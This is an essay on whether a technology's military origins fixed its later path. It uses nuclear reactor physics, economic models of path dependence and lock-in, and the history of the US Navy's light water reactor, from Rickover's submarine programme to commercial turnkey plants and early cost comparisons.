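# Does the context of invention shape how a technology is used? Nuclear power, thorium reactors and AI

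## The claim, and the background needed to test it

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat that atomic nuclei release when they split. Engineers have built many kinds of reactor, which differ in their fuel, the material that carries off the heat and the material that slows the neutrons. Light water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry off the heat and to slow the neutrons, dominate the world market. The United States Navy developed the main type of light water reactor to drive submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, and American utilities began to order large civilian plants of the same general kind in the following decade.

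One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, concluded from that sequence that people who address an issue early set the framework for later events. The commenter wrote that people developed nuclear energy, both bombs and power stations, "from a military perspective first", and that this influenced what followed. The commenter gave two results: light water reactors dominate, and even in the 1960s there was serious debate about using nuclear weapons tactically, as ordinary arms on a battlefield. Another participant had already objected that the bomb's makers did settle its ethics and safety in advance, in a grim sense, because they knew it would kill everyone within a certain radius and built it for that purpose.

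### What the claim could mean

"Context of invention" here means who paid for a technology's early development, for what purpose and under what constraints. That context might explain which of several competing designs wins, what people use the technology for, how safe it is, or who controls it. It can explain one of these without explaining the others. For example, a navy could hand the power industry a reactor and have no say in how the industry used it, and a weapons programme could leave a government in control of all the country's uranium without favouring any reactor. The LessWrong comment covers two of these outcomes, since the dominance of light water reactors concerns design and the debate over tactical weapons concerns use.

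The claim also varies in strength. The strongest version is that origin determines use, so a technology the military paid for stays military in purpose and character. One clear counterexample would refute this version, such as a design with a military origin that civilians then ran for decades for no military purpose, or a technology that later owners used for something its sponsors never wanted. The light water reactor is an awkward case for this version because utilities use it to generate electricity for sale, although the Navy wanted it for propulsion.

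A more careful version of the claim is that a technology's origin gives one design a head start, which may outlast the reasons for it. The commenter's remark about light water reactors depends on this version. Evidence against it would include a favoured design that lost anyway, a lead that disappeared once the military money stopped, or buyers with no stake in the leading design who compared the options from scratch and still chose it. Supporting it requires evidence that the winner won because of its early lead, since a historian can find some early advantage behind almost any winner.

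The weakest version of the claim is that a technology's origin is one influence on its use, alongside fuel supplies, costs, regulation and politics. Almost nobody would deny that, so the claim is informative only when someone states how large the influence of origin was compared with the others. It would be false if outcomes did not vary with origin once the other influences were accounted for. That would be the case if, for example, countries with and without weapons programmes bought the same reactors for the same reasons and had the same record of accidents.

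### How a reactor works

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two lighter ones, releasing heat and, on average, about 2.45 new neutrons. Exactly one of those must split another nucleus for the reaction to hold steady. The others leak out of the core or end up in nuclei that do not split, and much of reactor design involves managing this small surplus.

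Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at around 20,000 kilometres a second, but they split uranium-235 far more readily at around 2 kilometres a second. Designers therefore surround the fuel with a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow the neutrons when they collide. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. A coolant carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine. In a light water reactor, the same water serves as moderator and coolant. Other reactors use separate materials, such as graphite to slow the neutrons and a gas to remove the heat.

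The choice of moderator depends on the fuel. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. According to *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, a reactor that burns natural uranium can use only graphite or heavy water (water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope, deuterium) as its moderator, because both absorb few neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so a light water reactor needs enriched uranium, from a plant that raises the share of uranium-235 five- to sevenfold.

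A country that had no enrichment plant, and no one willing to sell it enriched fuel, could not run a light water reactor, whatever its generals or utilities preferred. This constraint on early development is part of the context of invention, but it need not reflect anyone's purpose. In *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, the nuclear engineer Touran (2020) notes that when scientists discovered fission in 1938, only a handful of arrangements could have sustained a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group had one working by 1942, with lumps of natural uranium in a lattice of very pure graphite. The first high-power reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, used the same fuel and moderator and were built to make plutonium for bombs.

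Graphite reactors thus have military origins at least as old as those of water reactors. Early military funding alone cannot explain why water prevailed over graphite, since the military funded both. The navy's need for a reactor that would fit in a submarine might explain it. Touran writes that neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor can be very compact.

Plutonium comes from the uranium-238 that does not split. A uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and becomes uranium-239. It soon emits an electron and becomes neptunium-239, then emits another and becomes plutonium-239. Slow neutrons split plutonium-239 much as they split uranium-235. In a power reactor, where fuel typically stays for three years, about two-thirds of the plutonium-239 splits where it formed and supplies roughly a third of the energy. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel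 makes some plutonium. Reactors are therefore dual-use, meaning that people can use them for civilian or military purposes, regardless of who invented them.

Thorium follows a parallel route. Physicists call a material fissile if slow neutrons can split it and so keep a chain reaction going, and fertile if it turns into a fissile material after absorbing a neutron. A simple rule separates the uranium and plutonium isotopes: slow neutrons split those with an odd number of neutrons in the nucleus. Uranium-235 has 143 and plutonium-239 has 145, so both are fissile. Uranium-238 has 146 and is only fertile. Thorium-232, the form in which thorium occurs in nature, has 142 and is fertile too. When it absorbs a neutron it becomes protactinium-233 by way of a short-lived isotope, and the protactinium decays into uranium-233, which has 141 neutrons and is, in the words of the World Nuclear Association,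 "an excellent fissile fuel". (It can also serve in weapons.)

Thorium cannot start a reactor by itself, because a core of pure thorium contains no nuclei that slow neutrons will split, and so has no source of the neutrons that would turn thorium into uranium-233. An operator has to add uranium or plutonium, which Vlasov, in *Thorium’s Long-Term Potential in Nuclear Energy* for the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls a "driver". Thorium is about three times as abundant as uranium. In a water-cooled reactor, or in a molten salt reactor (one whose fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt), it can yield more uranium-233 than the reactor consumes, which makes the reactor a breeder. An ordinary uranium reactor replaces only about 60 percent of the fissile nuclei it uses up. However, Vlasov reports that thorium currently costs more to extract than uranium, and that after irradiation it contains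 strong gamma emitters, so workers must make the recycled fuel by remote control.

Nuclear power therefore had to start with uranium, with or without a war. Anyone who blames the military for thorium's neglect has to explain why thorium was delayed longer than this order required.

### How an early lead can last

Physics limits the options at the start, but it does not explain why an early choice would persist after enrichment plants, rival designs and civilian buyers have all appeared. Economists use the term "path dependence" for cases where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options.

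Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the standard example. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert traces the usual gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to a small group of coal mines near Newcastle, where horses pulled wagons along primitive tramways. George Stephenson had worked with that gauge and used it for the steam railway. Builders of later lines matched the lines they connected to. More than half of the world's railway routes now use this gauge, long after the horse-drawn tramways disappeared, although engineers have usually favored a broader one.

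Copying makes sense in this case because a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbors use it. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Reactors don't have to match one another as connecting railways do, but they might still show increasing returns if builders learn from each plant how to make the next one cheaper or more reliable.

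The economist Brian Arthur made this precise with a model in his 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Buyers know what A and B are worth when they choose. Their payoff depends on how many people bought each technology before them and on nothing that happens later. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

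If all buyers are alike, the first buyer chooses the better of the two technologies, say A. That purchase improves A further, so the next buyer also chooses A, as does every buyer after that. Arthur pointed out that this can easily be the wrong result when the technologies improve at different rates, because buyers as a group might have gained more from a run of purchases of B.

The model can also include two kinds of buyer. R-buyers initially prefer A, and S-buyers initially prefer B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier purchases of each technology, an R-buyer gets a_R + r·n_A from A and b_R + r·n_B from B, where a_R is larger than b_R. An S-buyer gets a_S + s·n_A from A and b_S + s·n_B from B, where b_S is larger than a_S. At first, both kinds buy the technology they prefer. But an S-buyer will switch to A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, because the benefit of accumulated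 experience then outweighs the initial preference. An R-buyer will switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

Between those two thresholds, the lead rises and falls at random, depending on which kind of buyer arrives next. Eventually it crosses one of them. From then on, every buyer chooses the leading technology, so the lead can only grow. This is lock-in, a state in which an option stays dominant because switching costs more than any single adopter would gain. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order of their arrival, could predict that one technology would take the market but not which one.

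In the version of the model that Puffert reproduces, an R-buyer initially gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, an S-buyer gets the reverse, and every ten purchases of a technology raise its payoff by 1. A lead of 20 purchases therefore cancels the difference in taste of 2, and any larger lead locks the market in. If a navy places ten orders for A before the first civilian buys, A starts with a lead of 10, which leaves the market 10 purchases from A's threshold and 30 from B's. The standard formula for a random walk of this kind gives A about a three in four chance of taking the market, up from one in two. With more than twenty naval orders, A would be certain to win. So when buyers differ, a modest head start makes a technology more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it, and how much it helps depends on how much the buyers disagree.

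Arthur acknowledged that two technologies may share the market indefinitely if learning runs out, so that each one's payoff levels off. Arthur also did not think the model fit all energy technologies. Hydroelectric power grows more expensive as the good dam sites fill up, and most ways of generating power eventually show diminishing returns, so coal, water and nuclear plants should share the market more or less predictably. The model might still apply to competition among reactor designs, but only if each design improved as more were ordered, and kept improving for long enough to affect the outcome.

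### A worked example

Two simple formulas show how a design with a head start can beat a better one. Suppose all buyers are alike. Design A is worth 5 to its next buyer, plus 0.2 for every earlier order of A. Design B is worth 6, plus 0.3 for every earlier order of B. B starts higher and gains more with each order, so it is the better design whenever the two have the same number of orders.

Suppose that before any civilian buys a reactor, a navy orders ten of design A for its own reasons. A's payoff to the next buyer is now 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, while B, with no orders, still has a payoff of 6. The first civilian buyer makes no mistake in choosing A, and neither does the next, who compares 7.2 with 6, or any buyer after that.

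| Civilian orders so far, all for A | A pays the next buyer | B pays the next buyer | B would have paid after as many orders of its own | Subsidy that makes the next buyer indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 30 | 13 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 40 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 50 | 17 | 6 | 21 | 11 |

After fifty civilian orders, A's payoff is 17. If the same fifty buyers had ordered B instead, its payoff would have been 21, even though B would have had only fifty orders in total, compared with A's sixty.

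With a head start of h orders, A's payoff is 5 + 0.2h, which is more than 6 whenever h is greater than 5. Six naval orders would therefore have had the same effect as ten or a hundred. With only four, A's payoff would have been 5.8, so the first civilian buyer would have chosen B, and B would have taken over the market. The outcome depends on a difference of two early orders, placed by a customer who was not thinking about electricity.

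The last column shows the cost of undoing the choice. At the outset, a subsidy of just over 1 persuades a buyer to take B. Each order for A adds 0.2 to the subsidy needed, which reaches 11 after fifty orders. Support must continue until B has caught up. At the outset this takes four orders (with subsidies of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1), for a total of 2.2, after which B's payoff is 7.2 and buyers choose it without a subsidy. After fifty civilian orders for A, it takes thirty-seven subsidised orders, for a total of about 207. The same arithmetic underlies Arthur's warning that small subsidies to an excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones can drive the incumbent out.

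### The option nobody tries

In the worked example, everyone knows B's current payoff. Buyers of a new kind of power station have less to go on, because nobody knows how well an unbuilt design will perform. The economist Robin Cowan, whose history of reactor choice is the main scholarly source for the claim about the Navy, built a model of this uncertainty that starts from a problem in probability theory called the "multiarmed bandit". Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes it as a slot machine with several arms, each with a different and unknown chance of paying out. The player pulls one arm at a time and tries to win as much as possible over the whole session. Besides any winnings, each pull teaches the player a little about that arm but nothing about the others.

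Some invented figures show the difficulty. Design A is familiar and pays 7. Design B is untried, with a one-in-three chance of paying 12 and a two-in-three chance of paying 3, so on average it pays 6. A utility that wants a single power station should order A, and so should the next utility, because it knows no more about B than the first did. B may well be the better design, but no one will find out, because no utility has a reason to order it.

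Someone choosing ten stations in a row would reason differently. Ten of A yield 70. If the first station is a B, there is one chance in three that the design turns out to yield 12, and ten of them yield 120. There are two chances in three that the first station yields a little less than an A would, and nine of A after it bring the total to 66. The average is 84, so the trial is worth making. But the risk falls on the first station and the benefit goes to the nine later ones, so separate buyers have no reason to try B first.

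In Cowan's model, as in Arthur's, each order improves the chosen technology. It also removes doubts about how good that technology is. Cowan (1991) showed in *Tortoises and Hares* that a central authority can raise the expected value of the whole process by directing the choices. But one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. For example, a good design can have an unlucky first plant, and a planner who sees the poor result will reasonably stop paying for more.

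The bandit model implies that the claim is hard to test on history. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. But where lock-in occurred, the losing design never received the plants, money and years that would have revealed its worth, so the evidence is thinnest where the claim would be most interesting. People who say that a neglected reactor would have been better are often comparing a mature machine, with its known faults, to a design on paper.

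### How much of this is avoidable error?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think stories of this kind prove much less than their tellers suppose. They agree that history has lasting effects, but doubt that it often leaves people with an inferior outcome that somebody could have avoided. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they sort path dependence into degrees and criticize other writers for proving a weak degree and then claiming the strong one.

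First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice had lasting effects but did no harm, as when one of two equally good designs was adopted first. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. Railway gauge looks like an example. Stephenson could not foresee express trains, and many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, though they do not think the gains would justify the cost of converting. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to take a better path even though someone knew, or could have found out, that it was better, and a feasible arrangement existed for taking it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error "remediable". They strongly doubt that it is likely to occur and, Puffert reports, asserted that nobody had demonstrated a single real example.

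Their argument against Arthur's model is that it leaves out what people do to escape such traps. The argument applies equally to the example of the two designs. Buyers who know both formulas can work out that, with the Navy's ten orders in place, the first ten civilian buyers do worse with B than with A, the eleventh does equally well, and every later buyer does better. B's total payoff is higher once the civilian market exceeds 21 orders. In a market of fifty, B yields 667.5 and A yields 595.

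A company that owned design B could profit from that difference. It could spend 2.2 subsidizing its first four customers, then raise its price as the design improved. Over the remaining forty-six orders, it could collect up to about 320 and still leave every customer as well off as with an A at 7. The owner of A, if there was one, could cut prices in response but would have a smaller future surplus to draw on. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the inferior design can win only if someone knows enough to choose correctly yet fails to profit from it, while the buyers know little beyond their own next payoff. They consider these conditions very restrictive.

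The right choice can also change over time. After fifty civilian orders for A, a general switch to B pays for itself only if more than 221 further orders follow. If the industry expects another hundred, staying with A is the right decision, even though B would have been the better choice at the start.

Defenders of path dependence reply that their argument never depended on errors being avoidable. Paul David, the economist whose account of the QWERTY keyboard made the idea famous, thought the third degree was incoherent when examined closely. Puffert replies that most of the interesting cases involve poor foresight, which the critics classify as second degree and then treat as harmless. Lock-in can happen too early, before anyone has learned what the alternatives are worth. Australia still has three regional railway gauges, which suggests that a mistake can do harm even when nobody foresaw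 it.

The critics have a better record on particular cases than on the general question. David had repeated reports that the Dvorak keyboard was dramatically faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis traced these reports to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. (Another authority that Puffert consulted puts it at about 10 percent.) That is far too little to justify retraining the world's typists. Claims about a losing reactor design need the same scrutiny, because they often come from the people who wanted to build it.

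The best candidate for the third degree may be the British coal wagon. Britain's railways kept hauling coal in tiny, badly braked wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports one historian's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other private owners held the wagons, regulation protected their rights, and the railways stood to save little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came soon after the government nationalized the railways and the coal industry. Nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the rules sooner, so a critic can still question this example.

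Early nuclear power fits the critics' picture of a market poorly. Their main remedy for lock-in is a private owner who invests in the better technology and profits from it later. Touran recounts that private firms in the United States could not own and operate reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Before that, the government decided which designs to develop. A government can also take a long view that separate buyers cannot. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves class Cowan's model as remediable error because a planner could in principle do better, though whether any actual government would have done so depends on what it knew and wanted.

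To meet the objection in full, a case must therefore satisfy four conditions. First, the early military orders gave one design a lead it would not otherwise have had, and experience kept improving that design while its rivals did not improve. Second, there is evidence, if possible from plants that operated, that a rival would have done better with equal development. Third, people at the time knew this or could have found it out at a reasonable cost. Fourth, there was a workable way to act on that knowledge that cost less than the gain.

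The head-start version of the claim requires only evidence of the early lead and the learning that followed, not evidence that a different result would have been better. The further evidence is needed when someone claims that nuclear power would have been cheaper or safer with a different beginning, and that somebody should have made that happen. The LessWrong commenter's advice to get out ahead of an issue depends on this stronger claim, because moving first is of little use without knowing, at that early stage, which framework will turn out to be better.

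## The United States Navy and the light water reactor

In Cowan's history of reactor choice, the Navy picked water-cooled reactors for submarines and spent heavily to make them work. A government that wanted prestige and two manufacturers that wanted orders then took the same technology to civilian buyers before rival designs were ready. Cowan also argued that light water was probably not the best way to make electricity. There is strong evidence that the Navy gave light water a head start, but much weaker evidence that it displaced a better reactor, and some of the figures Cowan collected count against that claim.

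### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

The Navy's interest in nuclear engines is older than the atomic bomb project. In January 1939 Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory heard Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announce that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. Within days he asked for support to study nuclear power for submarines, and he received $1,500. Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959* describes this as the first money the American government spent on fission.

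The war then turned nuclear research towards weapons. In June 1946 the Navy sent five officers and three civilians to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites used to build the atomic bomb, to learn what was known about reactors. Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer who had run the Navy's shipboard electrical work during the war, put himself in charge of the officers. According to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, an official history (Duncan, 1990), nobody knew which design could drive a submarine, what should carry off the heat, or which metals would survive long exposure to radiation.

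By 1949 Rickover headed a joint office of the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear development, both military and commercial, from 1947 to 1975. The AEC was responsible for designing and developing naval reactors, with some money from the Navy, and paid for the power plants of the first two nuclear submarines. The Navy therefore set the purpose and requirements for a reactor that a civilian agency largely funded. Many senior naval officers had other priorities. The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book recalls that in 1947 his superiors mainly wanted nuclear weapons on aircraft carriers, and told him that too much interest in Rickover would hurt his career.

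A submarine reactor and its shielding must fit inside a narrow hull, which favoured water because it allows a compact core. But a small core loses many neutrons through its surface, and the water absorbs more, so Rickover's reactors used highly enriched uranium. Although the Navy did not want reactors for making bomb material, it could fuel them only because the government had already built enrichment plants for bombs. A power company, by contrast, has room for a large core and cares a great deal about the price of fuel.

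Rickover's office considered three coolants: water, liquid metal and gas. It gave up on gas for ships in 1949 and tested the other two at full scale. In a pressurized water reactor, pumps drive water through the core under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. That water becomes radioactive, so it stays in a closed loop and heats a second supply of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. Others had invented this arrangement, but Rickover's office made it practical by developing materials and parts that nobody could yet buy.

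One of these was the metal that holds the fuel, which has to resist hot water and absorb few neutrons. Zirconium resisted corrosion well, but in early measurements it appeared to absorb too many neutrons. In late 1947 the Oak Ridge physicist Herbert Pomerance found that an impurity, hafnium, caused most of the absorption. Rickover committed the programme to purified zirconium before anyone could produce it in quantity. Bovey reports that American firms made about 86 pounds of the metal in 1948, at $135 to $235 a pound. In 1955 the AEC signed contracts for 2.2 million pounds a year at $4.80 to $8.00 a pound. Anyone who later wanted to build a civilian water reactor could therefore buy the right metal cheaply.

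Rickover had the *Nautilus* and a land version of its power plant built at nearly the same time. The land version, Mark I, stood in the Idaho desert. It first turned a shaft with useful power on 31 May 1953, and in June it reached full power and completed a simulated voyage across the Atlantic. After the *Nautilus* put to sea in 1955, it repeatedly broke records for long, fast underwater voyages.

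The second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium. Its reactor had started out as something else. General Electric began work in 1946 on a sodium-cooled breeder that was meant to generate power, and in 1950 the AEC cancelled that project and redirected the work to ships. The *Seawolf* went to sea in 1957 and suffered a series of maintenance problems caused by its coolant, and the Navy replaced the reactor with a pressurized water one. (Bovey dates the replacement to 1959 and Cowan to late 1956, which may be when the Navy decided on it.)

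The Navy chose water after paying for a trial of water-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, with a land prototype and a ship for each, so its choice rested on more than habit or luck. But the trial showed only which reactor was better for a submarine, not which would make the cheapest electricity on land. It also left out gas-cooled reactors, which were already out of contention.

### A carrier reactor becomes a power station

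Rickover's office was also working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. In early 1953 the Eisenhower administration shelved the project to save money, but was willing to revive it as a civilian power station. Eisenhower wanted the United States to build the world's first large nuclear power plant, and the AEC considered pressurized water reactors promising for commercial use.

Members of the AEC's own reactor division opposed the plan. They argued that pressurized water reactors used too much scarce uranium-235 for civilian use, and that a plant derived from the carrier design would be too small to be economically meaningful. They also warned that building it for international prestige could distort the development of nuclear technology. They objected to Rickover himself as well, because they expected him to dominate any civilian programme that included him. The commissioners gave him the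 project anyway on 16 June 1953, and reaffirmed the decision in July after a new chairman took over.

Officials had described the danger of favouring one design too early ten years before utilities began to order commercial plants. However, Duncan's account of their case contains no evidence that another reactor would have done better. The officials had identified a risk, but Liebowitz and Margolis require more knowledge than that to call a choice an avoidable error.

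In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would help other countries to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. A working power station now had diplomatic value, and other countries were building their own. A small Soviet plant began supplying electricity in 1954, and Britain's Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for weapons, followed in 1956.

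The American station, at Shippingport near Pittsburgh, reached its full output of 60 megawatts on 23 December 1957. The AEC owned the reactor. The local utility, Duquesne Light, provided the site and the turbine, contributed $5 million towards the reactor, and bought the steam.

Shippingport was more than a ship's engine on land. Its first core contained two kinds of fuel. A "seed" of highly enriched uranium kept the chain reaction going, and its neutrons turned some of the surrounding "blanket" of natural uranium into plutonium, which split in turn. By Duncan's account the blanket supplied more than half of the power. The first seed, designed for the equivalent of 3,000 hours at full power, lasted 5,806. (The station later ran on a thorium core.)

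The blanket also led to the fuel that civilian plants widely adopted. Bettis, the laboratory that Westinghouse ran for the AEC, had planned to make the blanket from a uranium alloy, but samples corroded badly in tests. On 26 April 1955 Rickover switched to uranium dioxide in tubes of zirconium alloy. Uranium dioxide is already oxidized, so hot water corrodes it very little. Commercial builders kept this fuel but dropped the seed-and-blanket arrangement. Within a few years, engineers were adapting the reactor to electricity production, and the civilian industry was choosing which parts of the Navy's work to keep.

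John McCone, who became chairman of the AEC in 1958, toured Shippingport and the naval laboratories that September. He admired the engineering but thought Rickover's methods were so elaborate and expensive that a civilian industry was unlikely to adopt them. He also thought many companies were investing huge sums in a field they did not understand, hoping that advances in technology would rescue them.

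### Subsidies, fixed prices and a rush of orders

American subsidies helped to spread light water reactors abroad. In 1958 the United States agreed with Euratom, the joint atomic energy organization of six western European countries, to build American-type reactors in Europe with a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. It offered loans, enriched uranium and guarantees on the fuel. The programme led to only three plants, in Italy, France and West Germany, but all three used light water reactors. Cowan gives these subsidies much of the credit for bringing light water to Europe, where Britain and France had been developing gas-cooled, graphite-moderated (gas-graphite) reactors. Buyers of light water reactors also had to get their enriched fuel from the United States at that time, so the bomb programme's enrichment plants gave Washington some control over foreign reactors.

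At home, the AEC offered limited help to utilities willing to build demonstration plants. It supported other designs as well as light water reactors. Duncan lists sixteen prototypes besides Shippingport that were operating, under construction or planned at the end of 1961, of which eleven were light water reactors and five used other designs.

Commercial orders began in 1963, when General Electric and then Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at a fixed price. These were called "turnkey" plants because the buyer had only to turn the key. Cowan counts 13. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, counts 14, including two that also belonged to the AEC's demonstration programme. Both manufacturers lost a lot of money on these contracts, but the low prices helped persuade utilities that nuclear plants were cheap,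 and many later ordered plants without a price guarantee.

The first full-scale commercial plants started up in 1968 and 1969, and by then utilities had already ordered 70,000 megawatts of new capacity. Almost none of those buyers could have known what a large light water plant really cost to build and run.

In Arthur's model, buyers choose a design that earlier orders have already improved. American utilities in the 1960s relied instead on a forecast of improvement, which was wrong about costs. Gillespie and colleagues found that real construction costs and building times rose throughout the period, a pattern they call a "reverse learning curve". The likely causes include stricter safety requirements, larger and more complex designs, and inexperienced buyers, about half of whom bought only one reactor, but Gillespie and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed.

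A technology can stay locked in even as its costs rise, if switching would cost even more. Regulation made switching expensive. *Small Nuclear Reactors for Military Installations* (Andres and Breetz, 2011) notes that American licensing procedures had developed around light water reactors. Regulators had estimated that new guides and reviews for small reactors could take a decade to prepare. A utility that wanted an unfamiliar design would therefore have to wait and pay while officials worked out how to assess it. Trained operators and an established fuel supply also favour the existing technology.

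The turnkey contracts also complicate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that private owners can rescue a better technology by investing in it early. General Electric and Westinghouse accepted early losses to win a market, but they spent the money on the technology they already had, which a decade of government contracts had helped them develop. Such private investment can strengthen one technology's head start as well as help another overcome it.

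### Was another reactor cheaper?

Cowan collected cost estimates that experts made before the rush of orders. Light water did best in the earliest ones. In studies by American industrial groups between 1951 and 1953, the cheapest design was a boiling water reactor, in which the cooling water turns to steam inside the core. Its estimated cost was 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Gas-graphite did best in later estimates.

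| Estimate | Gas-graphite | Light water | Extra cost of light water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, from data presented at a 1955 conference in Geneva | 4.7 | 14.7 | 213% |
| Project Size-Up (1957), plants in Britain | 8.0 | 13.1 | 64% |
| Project Size-Up (1957), plants in the United States | 17.9 | 19.6 | 9% |

These numbers are a weak basis for saying that the wrong reactor won. Estimates for light water ranged from 6.4 to 19.6 mills within about six years, and no one had run a large commercial plant of that kind. The gap in Lane's figures is very large, but two years later Project Size-Up found a much smaller one, and almost none for American plants. A difference of 9 percent between two designs on paper is much smaller than the errors utilities later made in estimating the cost of plants they had ordered.

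The two rows from Project Size-Up also suggest that the best reactor depended on the country. Moving the gas-graphite plant from Britain to the United States more than doubles its cost, while the cost of the light water plant rises by half. One likely reason is the price of capital. The cost of a kilowatt-hour is roughly

cost = (r × K) / H + f

Here K is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, r is the share of that cost the owner must cover each year in interest, taxes and depreciation, H is the number of full-power hours the plant runs in a year, and f is the cost of fuel and operation per kilowatt-hour.

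Suppose a gas-graphite plant costs $300 per kilowatt to build and 1 mill per kilowatt-hour to fuel and operate, while a light water plant costs $200 and 2.5 mills. Both run for 7,000 hours a year. If the annual capital charge, r, is 7 percent, gas-graphite electricity costs 3 + 1 = 4 mills per kilowatt-hour and light water electricity costs 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. If r is 14 percent, gas-graphite costs 6 + 1 = 7 mills and light water becomes the cheaper option at 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. These figures are invented, but early gas-graphite plants were expensive to build and cheap to fuel, and Britain's state-owned electricity industry could borrow more cheaply than private American utilities. The two countries could therefore have chosen different reactors without either making a mistake. However, Project Size-Up put gas-graphite slightly ahead even in the United States.

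Cowan also compared the load factors of reactors up to 1987. A load factor is the electricity a plant produces as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. A plant that runs for more hours spreads its building cost over more electricity, which is the effect of H in the formula. Heavy water reactors, which can refuel without shutting down, had higher load factors than light water reactors. This is better evidence than an estimate on paper because it comes from working plants. But load factors measure only reliability, and heavy water reactors have costs of their own, including the heavy water.

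The comparison is also out of date. American light water plants had an average load factor below 60 percent in the mid-1980s but have averaged around 90 percent since the early 2000s, largely because operators learned to refuel faster and prevent breakdowns. The poor figures of the 1980s were therefore not inherent in the design. Defenders of Cowan could reply that a rival design might have improved as much with hundreds of plants and several decades of operation.

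During a discussion of civilian power at a congressional hearing in April 1957, Representative Chet Holifield asked Rickover which reactor he would choose. By Bovey's account, Rickover answered, "Gas cooled." Several committee members were enthusiastic about gas-cooled reactors and had been pressing him, so he may have been telling them what they wanted to hear. Still, his answer is hard to dismiss, because he had made pressurized water reactors work and his own water-cooled power station was months from completion.

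Cowan admitted that nobody can definitively document that light water is inferior, and this seems right. The figures show that informed people had reasons to prefer another reactor, especially outside the United States, but not that American utilities would have produced cheaper electricity with one.

### How much of the lead came from the Navy?

The Navy's programme developed only one of the two main types of light water reactor, the pressurized water reactor. The other type, the boiling water reactor, came largely from General Electric and Argonne, an AEC laboratory near Chicago. It needs no second loop because steam from the core goes straight to the turbine. General Electric's first big naval project was the sodium reactor for the *Seawolf*, but the company sold boiling water reactors to utilities. One of these, at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, was the first turnkey plant.

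Although the Navy chose the pressurized water reactor, the boiling water reactor competed with it on fairly equal terms in the United States, and Gillespie and colleagues found no sign that the differences between the two helped or hurt any manufacturer. The Navy's choice therefore did not decide the market, but its work could still have helped both types. Its research on zirconium and on how hot water corrodes metal was useful to any builder of water-cooled reactors, and the school it founded with Oak Ridge eventually trained hundreds of engineers for the nuclear industry. The Navy thus gave a head start to water cooling in general more than to one reactor, which was a substantial influence but a less direct one than adapting a submarine reactor for use on land.

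Gillespie and colleagues instead argue that light water won because it gave the most economical and reliable results in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants. The AEC also tried heavy water reactors, fast breeders, sodium-graphite reactors and reactors that used an organic liquid as the moderator. After the alternatives failed in the second round of demonstrations, the agency put most of its effort into light water. If this is right, the government did what Cowan's slot-machine player should do: it tried several arms and stayed with the one that paid best.

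This is the most direct reply to Cowan, but the trials were unequal. Light water reactors had already had years of naval development, and their materials and many of their components had been tested, while a rival design might get one small plant. An early failure is weak evidence of how the tenth plant would have performed. Gillespie and colleagues also do not name the gas-graphite reactor among the failed alternatives, although most of Cowan's cost figures favour it. Their evidence makes it harder to call the AEC's decision unreasonable, but it does not settle whether the decision was correct.

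The Navy's head start was one of several causes. The government wanted a power station quickly for Cold War prestige, and because of the naval programme, a water reactor was the one it could build quickly. Without the naval work, the same hurry might have favoured graphite, which the government already knew from its plutonium reactors at Hanford. The AEC could have waited for results from several designs if it had not been in a hurry. The turnkey prices then produced a wave of orders that neither the Navy nor the AEC had arranged. Each later step favoured the technology that was furthest ahead after the previous one.

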